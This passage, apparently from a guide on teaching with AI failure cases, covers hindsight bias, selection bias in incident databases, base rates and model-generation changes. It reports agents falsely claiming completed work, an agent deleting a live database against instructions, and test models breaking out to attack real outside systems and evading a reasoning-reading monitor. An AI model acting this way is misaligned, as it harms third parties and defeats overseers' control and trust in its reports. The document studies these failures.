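Participants should write down a forecast before they learn the ending, because they won't accurately remember afterward what they expected. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. When asked later to recall their estimates, people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* also found that people's memories of their expectations shifted toward the outcome, even though they rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them. So people who think an outcome was hard to foresee can still misremember what they predicted.

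For the furniture store case, participants could write down the chance that within three months the agent will do something the manager wouldn't approve, say what it would be, and mark the three facts that worry them most. The facilitator can keep these answers for later groups. If earlier participants gave the agent a 15% chance of misbehaving and only one in ten marked the supplier's remark, anyone would find it hard to insist that the danger was obvious.

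Writing down a forecast helps people remember what they thought, but it doesn't stop them from reinterpreting the facts. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), groups of doctors discussed a psychiatric patient and were told the outcome halfway through. The doctors kept the treatment plans they had favored but began to read the evidence differently. Those who learned that the patient had killed someone pointed to passages about danger to others that they had paid less attention to before. These preliminary results come from ten participants, so they are only suggestive.

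Arguing that a case could have ended differently has the best evidence of any remedy for hindsight bias. In a 1988 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues, which Roese and Vohs describe, physicians read about a patient's symptoms and learned which of several diagnoses was correct. Some also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been correct. They showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some. Studies in accounting, law and political analysis have found similar benefits.

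The technique can backfire in two ways. First, people who try to think of ten other endings find it hard and take that as a sign that the real ending was inevitable, so Roese and Vohs recommend no more than two or three. Second, a thought like "If only the manager had set a daily limit" explains the failure neatly, which makes it seem more predictable. The facilitator should therefore first ask how the same launch could have gone well. Perhaps few customers would have claimed more than $200, or an accountant would have noticed the split payments in the first week. Once the group has taken those endings seriously, it can discuss what the store should change.

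Including cases that ended well, which Plaum and colleagues also favor, introduces outcome bias in the other direction, as in the chest pain case. Some cases should therefore describe a poor decision that turned out fine. A facilitator could also give half the group a good ending to the furniture store case and the other half the bad one, have everyone rate the manager's decision, and then show both sets of ratings. In a small group, the difference might be due to chance. Still, people who have just seen their own ratings differ may take the bias more seriously than those who have only been warned about it, although that is a guess.

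Relying on experienced reviewers is a weaker safeguard. Roese and Vohs report that an early analysis of past studies found less hindsight bias among experts, but a later, larger one found no relationship between expertise and the bias. The Dutch physicians' years of experience also made no difference to their ratings of care.

### Imagining the failure before launch

Gary Klein, the psychologist who studied fire commanders, also developed the premortem, an exercise meant to make use of hindsight. Before a project starts, the team imagines that it has already failed badly. Each person writes down why, and the group goes through the reasons.

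There is some reason to expect this exercise to produce ideas. In Fischhoff's third experiment, students who had learned an ending gave more reasons for their estimates than students who hadn't, perhaps because they knew where to look. An imagined ending may have a similar effect, although his students thought theirs were real. The exercise also takes place before anything has gone wrong, so participants don't have to criticize a colleague's past decision. An employee at the furniture store who would never have said "I think this will fail" might write "it found a way around the limit."

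But the same exercise could make failure seem too likely. A team that has just spent half an hour explaining a disaster may cancel a good project. Listing more reasons for failure, or more possible harms, doesn't necessarily make a forecast more accurate. Participants should therefore record their forecasts before the premortem and, if they revise them afterward, keep both versions to see which was more accurate. They could also spend a few minutes imagining that the launch succeeded and explaining why.

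The reasons are most useful if the team can check them. If somebody writes that the agent got around the $200 limit by splitting claims, the manager can rerun the trial with larger claims and see how often the agent splits them.

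## Which failures become cases

A facilitator can keep hindsight out of a case and still mislead the class if the case is unusual. Most AI failures never become cases. Somebody has to notice, report and publish the failure, and then a case writer has to choose it and condense it to a few pages. The failures that become cases differ from the rest, so a library of cases gives a distorted picture of what goes wrong.

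*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar series of filters between a harm and a public database, and points out that their biases multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dramatic failure has an 80% chance of passing each of four filters (being noticed, reported, published and chosen) and a quiet failure has a 40% chance. About 41% of the dramatic failures would become cases, but under 3% of the quiet ones. If both kinds happened equally often, the library would hold 16 dramatic failures for every quiet one.

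### Failures nobody notices

Users rarely say so when an AI system fails them. Potts and Sudhof (*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, 2026) used a language model to look for failures in 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. It found failures in 62,557 of them. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of trouble; in 12% the failure was visible, and the other 9% were mixed. The invisible failures included wrong answers that the user accepted, answers to a slightly different question, and conversations that the user abandoned.

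A user who doesn't react to a failure may still have noticed it. In 63% of all conversations the user sent only one message, so she could have seen the error and left. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible, which is probably a better guide to how often people overlook or tolerate a failure when they have the chance to object. A deployer who relies on complaints will still miss many failures.

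These models are now old, so Potts and Sudhof had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the messages from 2,000 of the single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this means little because no user saw the new answers and could complain about them. The fall in the failure rate is better evidence, although Opus 4.6 also judged the answers.

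The failures that users point out are not a representative sample either. Visible failures were most overrepresented in software development, where many users are experts and can test the output. A library built from complaints will therefore contain many coding cases. It will also overrepresent fluent users, whose failures were visible far more often in another study by the same researchers.

Agents can fail without any visible sign. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tested agents on business tasks such as refunds and patient-record tickets. The most common failure, found in 290 of the 918 runs with a violation, was falsely claiming to have made a change. The data stay the same, and a customer or colleague believes the work is done until somebody checks. People notice a deleted database much sooner than a refund that never went out, so the deletion is more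 likely to become a case.

### Failures that stay inside the organization

Many hospital failures never reach the M&M conference, even though reporting them is part of the job. *Identification of Surgical Complications and Deaths* (Hutter, Rowell and colleagues, 2006) compared a year of conferences in one general surgery division at Massachusetts General Hospital with a nurse's review of a sample of that year's patients for a national quality program.

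| | M&M conference | Nurse reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Patients covered | 5,905 | 1,439 (a 24% sample) |
| Deaths | 53 (0.9%) | 28 (1.9%) |
| Complication rate | 6.4% | 28.9% |

The conference missed about three-quarters of the complications. The Hospitalist's *Deaths, Complications Missed in Meetings* reports that the conference also missed half of the 28 deaths that the nurse found. Of those 14 patients, seven died after moving to a medical service or as outpatients, six died of their underlying disease, and one had incomplete data. So surgeons may have lost track of some patients and seen no lesson in others. A deployer could miss failures in the same two ways. Another department may discover an agent's wrong invoice months later, or the team may blame the customer's messy records.

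David Flum, a surgeon who commented on the study, said that the conferences were "never really intended to be a surveillance system". He also thought there was nothing to learn from some deaths, as when surgeons opened a patient and found widespread cancer. This is a fair defense of the conference as a place to teach, but a doctor who attends every week can easily come to think she knows how often things go wrong, and at this hospital she would have greatly underestimated it. In response, the hospital spent $100,000 to build an online reporting tool and bring its own complication rates into the meetings.

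Companies have less reason than hospitals to disclose their failures. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) predicts that reputational concerns will keep most agent failures private. The public hears mainly about the most dramatic ones, such as the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, while companies find subtler failures internally and don't disclose them.

Securities filings are one of the few places where companies must discuss their risks in public. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to US filings by the companies that had supplied or deployed the systems. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%, so somebody looking for cases will find very few in the filings. The law requires companies to disclose only what a reasonable investor would find important, and one misleading answer from a search engine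 hardly matters to Alphabet's shareholders. The incidents were also already in public databases, so the low figure isn't evidence of a cover-up.

Deployers' filings were also less informative than suppliers'. Companies that had only deployed the AI system had already warned of that type of risk in their filings in 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that had supplied it.

### How the catalogs fill up

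Public catalogs learn of most failures through journalists. The AI Incident Database also relies on volunteers. By Mengesha and colleagues' count, it had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named people. Most of the submitters who described their methods read an article about an incident and send it in, so the database's contents depend heavily on what those people read and in which languages. Its editors then accept or reject submissions under a growing set of rules because, according to the database, AI lacks the clear definitions that aviation has.

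The OECD's monitor uses software instead of volunteers. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models identify which groups describe an incident. Articles about the same event may be counted as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart, and general stories about a trend can be counted as incidents too. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 entries, which came down to three individual cases after they removed the duplicates and general stories.

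A third large catalog, the AIAAIC Repository, doesn't fill the gaps. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes all three as collections of incidents reported in the news. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* doesn't fill the gaps either. It sorts 1,600 entries from the AI Incident Database by risk and severity, and the Initiative warns that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable.

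News favors sudden, shocking events with an identifiable, preferably English-speaking victim. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a US chatbot whose offensive answer goes viral with a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The credit model may do more harm, but reporters are unlikely to hear of it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that a child's dependence on a chatbot builds up slowly and rarely produces an event that anyone could report.

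Failures can also drop out of the news because they have become common. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine. If so, a class that relies on the database may hear less about the failures its students are most likely to face than about rarer ones.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to bypass news coverage by searching posts on X for screenshots and shared chats in which an AI system had deceived or disobeyed somebody, but they also filtered the posts strictly.

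| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a first check by a language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that a second model scored as clear evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

They conclude that conventional databases systematically underrepresent incidents of this kind. They found 65 incidents in the first month of the study and 319 in the last, four months later. More misbehavior could explain the increase, but so could more people using agents or posting better evidence. This method, too, depends on a user who notices the problem, takes a screenshot and decides to share it.

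### A registry that refuses to give rates

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which covers only agents, is the catalog closest to what deployers need. Kumar and colleagues gathered 602 candidate reports up to September 2026 and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. The researchers, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn that the registry can't yield failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble and the contents depend heavily on who publishes. Among records where a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved real harm, but this rises to 40% without the ten largest sources.

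In the catalog, real harm occurred in 8% of records where the system was an assistant and in 54% where it was fully autonomous. Because the records also differ in how they became public, these figures don't establish that autonomy makes harm more than six times as likely, though a class could easily draw that conclusion.

| How the record became public | Assistants: records with real harm | Fully autonomous: records with real harm |
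|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 2 of 3 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure without an attacker | 4 of 4 | 13 of 16 |
| Weakness disclosed by researchers or vendors | 1 of 57 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 7 of 83 | 32 of 59 |

Most of the assistant records come from people who found a weakness before anybody got hurt, while more than half of the autonomous system records come from attacks and accidents. Within each row, the two kinds of system look much more alike, though some rows have too few records to say more. Autonomy may still be dangerous, but the registry can't show whether it is, because the 54% figure mostly reflects how people hear of failures.

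### What the case leaves out

Several people simplify a failure before it reaches a classroom. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues note in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that journalists may merge incidents into a larger story and drop the specifics of each one. The database's editors then turn the articles into what its *Editorial and Research Guide* calls a "normalized account of an event". Researchers who sort the entries simplify them further. The study of incidents involving children, for example, recorded only one main failure mode for each incident.

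A case writer can't restore details that nobody published. Kumar and colleagues designed their registry to record how agents fail, but for 390 of the 487 records the sources don't show how the safeguards performed, and the agent's level of tool access is unknown in every record. Deployers make decisions about both. Paeth and colleagues add that even the organizations involved may not have the facts, because their logs recorded too little or were destroyed.

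The facilitator makes the final selection. She will probably prefer a case with a clear cause and a good story, which may be sensible for teaching one lesson. But after a year of sessions, participants will have seen a dozen failures with clear causes and may expect the next one to be just as easy to explain.

### Denrell's argument, reversed

Business schools have long taught too many successes and too few failures. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, Denrell (2003) argued that managers learn mostly from companies that still exist, and that books and the business press favor the successful ones. This makes risky practices look better than they are.

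Suppose 100 firms bet everything on one product and 100 firms spread their money. Half of the bold firms earn $2 million each and the other half earn nothing and close. Every cautious firm earns $1 million. Both groups average $1 million, but anyone who studies only the survivors will see bold firms earning twice as much as cautious ones.

According to Krakovsky (2004), Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and their talent for winning support from skeptics. Denrell thought an entrepreneur would also need both qualities "in order to fail spectacularly". He tells his students that all successful executives brush their teeth, which illustrates that a trait successful people share may not explain their success.

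A library of failures invites the opposite mistake from studying only successes. Suppose 50 firms close, all of them bold, while 50 other bold firms double their money. Someone who studies only the closed firms will conclude that boldness ruins companies. She is right that bold firms close more often, but she never sees the ones that succeeded. Likewise, a deployer who reads only about AI failures learns what harm a practice can do but nothing about its benefits.

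The library can also make a harmless practice look dangerous just because it is common. For example, all failed deployments have a password. Nobody would blame the password for the failures, but readers are more likely to blame other common features.

### Write access in 80% of failures

Suppose companies run 1,000 deployments of an AI agent. In 800 of them, the agent has write access, so it can change or delete data as well as read it. Forty deployments fail, including 32 with write access.

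| | Fails | Goes well | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write access | 32 | 768 | 800 | 4% |
| No write access | 8 | 192 | 200 | 4% |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 | 4% |

The failure rate is 4% both with and without write access. A library of all 40 failures will still show write access in 80% of its cases, because 80% of deployments have it. Someone who reads only the library could mistake write access for a leading cause.

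A deployer who takes the library's apparent advice and warns about every agent with write access will catch 80% of the failures. She will also raise a false alarm about 80% of the deployments that go well, so her d′ is zero. (The pattern has high coverage, in Stringham and colleagues' terms, but an error ratio of only 0.04.)

The library can't reveal this, because the same 40 cases would fit very different facts.

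| Deployments with write access | Share of failure cases with write access | Failure rate with it | Failure rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 of 1,000 | 80% | 8% | 1.3% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 4% | 4% |
| 950 of 1,000 | 80% | 3.4% | 16% |

In the top row, write access makes failure six times as likely. In the bottom row, agents without write access fail almost five times as often as agents with it, perhaps because companies withhold it from agents they already distrust. Someone who reads all 40 cases, however carefully, can't tell which row applies.

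Even if an agent that can delete records fails at the same rate as one that can only read them, its failures may do far more damage, and that would be a good reason to restrict it. The class would need to compare how bad the failures were as well as count them.

### What the library can still teach

One case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. In July 2025, the coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. A manager who believes that an agent will always obey a direct order can learn otherwise from this case. She doesn't need to know how often this happens to decide to keep a backup the agent can't reach.

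A case can also show how the failure happened, if the writer has good records. In the hypothetical refund case, the agent exceeded its $200 limit because the software checked each payment but not the total. Anyone can check whether another company's software has the same flaw, even if such failures are rare.

Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents, and found that every test involves an attacker who plants instructions for the agent to read. The registry contains 92 failures without any attacker, 87 of which did real harm. These cases show that such failures happen, and that an agent could pass all 1,054 tests without anyone having checked for them. They don't show that failures without attackers are more common or more important than those with attackers.

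A failure may be missing from the case library even though it has happened. If no case describes an agent that faked a safety check, for example, an agent may still have done so without anyone noticing.

### Successes for comparison

The most direct remedy is to include deployments that went well. In the write-access example, a facilitator who drew 40 of the 960 successes at random would find about 32 with write access, the same as among the failures. The class would see that write access doesn't distinguish the failures from the successes. Epidemiologists call this a case-control design and use it to compare risks without following everyone. Including successes also helps reduce hindsight bias.

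It is often better to match each failure with a success that involved similar work. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* found that models that never failed on refunds or patient-record tickets often failed on confidential fields, so a refund agent is a poor comparison for one that handles personnel files. But the facilitator shouldn't match on the feature she wants to examine. If she pairs every failed agent that had write access with a successful one that also had it, the two groups won't differ in write access, even if it contributed to the failures.

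Real successes are hard to identify because a deployment without complaints may have failed without anyone noticing. Somebody should check the records before adding it to the library as a success. Published success stories are even less reliable, since companies put them out as advertising. A library that pairs news reports of failures with vendors' accounts of successes would combine the biases of both.

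### Near misses

Near misses are useful because they show what stopped the harm, while public catalogs rarely mention safeguards that worked. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organizations make near misses easy to report, protect the people who raise concerns, and use the reports to update their tests and guidance. If a permission setting stops an agent from deleting a folder, the class can study the same mistake it would have studied after a successful deletion, without anyone having to defend the damage.

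But people still have to notice near misses and bother to report them. NASA has collected voluntary reports from aviation for decades, and Kumar and colleagues cite its warning that these reports can't show how often problems occur. A company that collects near misses will get more cases, and perhaps less dramatic ones, but it won't learn its failure rate, because near misses also don't show how many deployments had no trouble.

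### Random samples of logs

A company can estimate its failure rate by reviewing a random sample of logs, as Massachusetts General did when the nurse worked through hers. This is the only remedy here that finds failures nobody had noticed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study of web agents in which nearly 40% of the successful tasks involved a violation of the agents' policy. A reviewer who looked only at failed tasks would have missed those violations.

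Reading the logs isn't always enough. An agent may write "refund issued" without issuing a refund, so the reviewer also has to check the payment system. The logs also contain customer data, which someone has to protect.

Random samples work badly for rare failures. If 4% of deployments fail, a sample of 100 will contain about four failures, and judging from that sample alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%. If one in 1,000 fails, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including any failure, and the company would need to review about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. The company is therefore better off using random logs for common failures and public catalogs for rare, severe ones. A language model can do the first reading, as one did for Potts and Sudhof, with a person checking some of its classifications.

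### Stated base rates

The easiest remedy is to put a line at the top of each case, such as "40 of our 1,000 deployments failed, and 800 of the 1,000 had write access." Participants can then work out the two failure rates before discussing causes.

The line is only as accurate as its count of failures. Suppose the company finds three-quarters of the failures with write access, because people soon notice deleted files, but only a quarter of the others. It will know of 24 failures with write access and two without. Dividing by the correct totals gives 3% and 1%, so write access will look three times as dangerous even though it makes no difference to the failure rate. A company should therefore state how many failures it found and how it found them, and check its count against randomly chosen logs.

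For public cases, someone has to estimate the base rate from scattered sources. Mengesha and colleagues tried this for US conversations in which people sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The share that went wrong therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, while matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12. A reader who saw only the entries would think chatbots were getting worse at handling these conversations. The estimates are rough because the researchers applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and their own model gives only a 59% chance that use rose while harm per use fell.

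Few deployers will do that much work for one session. A company that keeps a list of all its AI uses and what each can access already has the totals for its own cases. For most cases from the news, the accurate label is "rate unknown".

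## Whether lessons from past models hold for new ones

Even a carefully estimated failure rate may apply only to the model it was measured on. Surgeons have less of this problem because their instruments and drugs change but patients' bodies don't, so a resident can still learn from a 1990 case of internal bleeding. Anthropic deployed Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, in June 2026 and was comparing it with a successor, Mythos 5.1, in September. A deployer who spends three months writing up a failure case may finish after her company has replaced the model.

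Teaching an old case causes false alarms if new models no longer have the fault. But if a facilitator drops the case too early and the fault returns, deployers will miss it.

### Three levels of lesson

A case can teach something about one model, about models in general, or about how people set the system up.

- A quirk belongs to one model or product. Ezell and colleagues describe how a change to the standing instructions of xAI's Grok chatbot in May 2025 led it to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
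- A tendency appears in many models, often from several developers. An example is pressing on with a task when it would be better to stop.
- A set-up weakness lies in the access, instructions or supervision that people gave the system.

Set-up weaknesses should last longest, because a new model usually gets the same permissions as the old one. Tendencies should come next, because developers train models in broadly similar ways, and a fault that comes from those methods may survive several generations. Quirks should disappear first, since a developer can sometimes remove one with a single update. Ezell and colleagues likewise expect the most common causes of failure in agents' design and training to change over time.

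How long a lesson stays useful also depends on its wording. "This test machine had an open connection" goes out of date once somebody closes the connection. "Nobody checked whether the test machine was sealed" could stay useful for decades. "People make mistakes" will always be true, but it is too general to help anyone predict anything.

### A simulation with a live connection

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in which its models got into real organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic had developed the models, but it was also using them for its own work in an environment that another firm had built, so it faced a deployer's decisions. The most serious incident involved Mythos 5. A case that stops at the decision might read like this:

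> A company wants to know how well its new AI model can break into computers. A partner firm has built a fictional target with secret information hidden inside. The model has been told that this is a simulation and that it has no internet access, but not which systems are off limits. The company has switched off the safeguards that customers get, to measure the model's full ability. A run may last more than a day, and nobody will watch it live. The company has run tests like this for over a year. Should it start this one?

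The test environment turned out to have internet access. Mythos 5 found the connection, concluded that the internet was part of the simulation, and released harmful software there. The software ran on 15 outside systems, and the model then entered a real security company's database.

Ezell and colleagues' framework sorts the causes of an AI agent incident into three groups. System factors are choices in building the agent, such as its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model (scaffolding). Contextual factors concern the particular use: the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. These errors come just before the harm, and system and contextual factors help produce them. The framework can be used to place a cause in these groups but not to establish how many models share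 it, so a facilitator has to judge that separately.

| Cause | Group in the framework | Level of lesson |
|---|---|---|
| The environment had a connection nobody knew about | Contextual (tools) | Set-up weakness |
| The instructions wrongly ruled out internet access | Contextual (information) | Set-up weakness |
| The instructions set no limits on where to search | Contextual (task) | Set-up weakness |
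| Nothing halted the run when it reached the internet | System (scaffolding) | Set-up weakness |
| The model took signs of the real internet for signs of a simulation | Cognitive (understanding) | Tendency |
| The model carried on although it might be harming someone | Cognitive (decision) | Tendency |
| The final version lacked some training in accepting failure | System (training) | Quirk |

Anthropic has fairly good evidence that Mythos 5 made an error of understanding. Researchers showed each result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment only three times, for about 1% of its actions. It could recognize the evidence but rarely did so while working on the task.

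The training cause is less certain. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and chose the one employees had found more usable. That version was trained without certain exercises, some of which rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake that probably contributed to the problem, though it found no single root cause.

In two of the other incidents, the agent had no way to give up, a set-up weakness that an ordinary company could easily repeat. An early version of the Opus 4.6 model accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to abandon it eight times, but the command didn't work, and it eventually broke into an outsider's system. In the other incident, an unreleased research model started looking elsewhere after its target shut down. When researchers replayed that moment and offered the model a permitted way to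 quit, it quit every time.

To test whether participants have grasped these causes, a facilitator needs a situation without hackers. This one is invented:

> A bus company is testing an AI agent that rebooks passengers after cancellations. The company's IT staff have copied the booking system and filled the copy with 500 invented passengers. They tell the agent this is a simulation. The agent passes if everyone has a seat within an hour, and it has no way to report that a task is impossible. The copy has 460 free seats. It also still has the live system's link to a partner coach company, which lets staff move the partner's passengers to later coaches.

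A participant who understands the case will predict that the agent may take seats from real people. She will ask somebody to check the link and give the agent a way to report that the seats have run out. Someone who learned only that AI models can hack will probably see no danger, because the agent has permission to use the link.

The facilitator can then change one fact and say that the IT staff have replaced the link with a dummy and confirmed that no request reaches the partner. Anyone who still predicts harm to the partner's passengers is raising a false alarm.

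### The same situation with other models

Researchers cannot tell from one model whether a behavior is specific to that model or a tendency that models share. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, have both put other models in similar situations.

In a July 2026 incident at UK AISI, Mythos 5 tried to plant harmful code in a stranger's software project. UK AISI reports that models went beyond the limits of the testing in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None were among the 44 runs with other models. Few failure cases come with totals like these, which suggest that the model mattered.

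In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic ran its own simulations and counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity or deceiving a person.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code (AISI) | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
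|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | – |

Mythos 5 did worst in both sets of tests, so the strength of the behavior looks like a quirk of that model. But most of the other models, including two from OpenAI, sometimes did the same thing, so the behavior itself is a more general tendency.

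Opus 5 looks nearly harmless in one column and fairly dangerous in the other, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action and used an automated tester that tried to provoke them. A company that retested the model with only one of these tests could get the wrong impression.

Asking a model what it would do is also a poor test. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed AISI's incident with added facts that made it clearer the target was a real person. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person. A deployer who questions an agent before launch may therefore get sensible answers but learn little about how it will behave halfway through a difficult job.

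### Meta, Google and OpenAI

Similar incidents happened at other developers in the same months, but the set-up wasn't always at fault in the same way.

Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) reports that an error by Meta's testing partner had given the model unintended internet access. Anthropic's incidents involved the same weakness, and possibly the same mistake. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) suggests that the partner was Irregular, which also built the tests in which Anthropic's models reached the internet. A facilitator therefore shouldn't present the Meta and Anthropic incidents as independent examples of how common unintended internet access is.

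Google confirmed that one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside systems. Järviniemi and colleagues cite this as further evidence that models from several developers attack real targets. The incident supports the lesson about a shared tendency but doesn't show that Google made the same set-up error.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. OpenAI's models, by contrast, broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. A deployer who had learned only to look for accidental connections would have found nothing wrong at AISI, and probably nothing at OpenAI.

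The timing of the disclosures can mislead too. They look like a sudden outbreak partly because companies had started checking for incidents. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted Meta's incident as the third of its kind in recent weeks. Anthropic went looking for incidents because OpenAI had just disclosed one, and it eventually found a case from January. The first two affected organizations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

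### Exceptions to the ranking

These incidents are some evidence against the claim that lessons about set-up last longest, because the models' tendency to attack outsiders recurred more reliably than any one set-up error.

Some set-up lessons also depend on how capable the model is. Sealing the test environment is good advice, but a seal that contained last year's model may not contain this year's, as OpenAI found. Other lessons depend on whether the model cooperates. In Anthropic's replays, a firm note that access was prohibited stopped Opus 4.7 from touching its real target at all. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder about the limits of the task was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. A case that recommends telling the agent what is off limits could therefore identify the cause correctly but propose a remedy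 that doesn't work on the next model.

Tendencies can fade or grow. In Anthropic's tests on ordinary computing tasks, attempts to get out of the test environment fell from 70% of runs with Sonnet 4.6 to none with Mythos 5.1. But in AISI's tests the rate of attempted attacks rose over three OpenAI models, from 0% to 7% and then 32%. A facilitator who dropped the case after GPT-5.5's clean result would have left her group unprepared for GPT-6 Astra. (Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its results were fabricated, so it might have behaved differently on the real internet.)

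A quirk can also outlive its replacement if a company keeps using the old model, for instance because another product depends on it.

The ranking still seems right for weaknesses whose remedy works even if the model is disobedient or highly skilled. If the bus company's agent has no link to the partner, it can't move the partner's passengers, however it reasons. Lessons about limits that the agent could ignore or get around belong lower in the ranking, alongside lessons about tendencies.

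### What a developer's account leaves out

A developer may revise its explanation of a failure. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning that the test set-up was the main cause. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. A teaching case written in July would have covered the problems with the set-up but missed the models' tendency towards biased reasoning and recklessness.

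The July account also reported that the newest model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, which Anthropic cautiously took as a possible sign of progress. When researchers later replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. A single run is weak evidence, whether it is reassuring or alarming. Every case should therefore include the date of its source account, and somebody should look for a newer account before each session.

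Some of the records are missing. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools. Anthropic published the transcript of Mythos 5's run, but said in July that it couldn't yet release the others without exposing the affected organizations. It attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with its partner, without explaining what each side had assumed or who should have checked. A deployer who buys AI systems from outside suppliers would probably find that explanation more useful than anything about the model's reasoning.

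Anthropic also has an interest in how readers take the story, because it sells these models. It argues that such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use and that customers' safeguards would have given further protection. Both claims may be true, but outsiders can't easily check them. Admissions that make a company look worse, such as the one about training, deserve more trust. Anthropic also admits that one of its monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. Deployers can use that finding directly, because an agent's justifications for its actions may make a monitor less likely to flag them.

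Outside reviewers fill only some of the gaps. Järviniemi and colleagues also found biased reasoning in Mythos 5, using a different incident, but they lacked detailed information about its training. They work for AISI, which has an interest in how people see an incident that happened in its own test. Reviewers may also have limited access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it redacted nothing. Anthropic has agreed to give their organization, the evaluator METR, much wider access to transcripts and staff for the four incidents.

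### Types of failure that recur

A larger set of incidents might show which lessons last. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public catalogs into 12 types of failure between people and agents. All 12 types appeared both in incidents where a person took part at every step and in incidents where the agent worked largely by itself.

This is encouraging for anyone who teaches with old cases, since agents now do much more by themselves than chatbots did in 2023. The types also seem fairly complete. The researchers checked 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, none of which needed a new type. (At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 incidents, or about a quarter of the total.)

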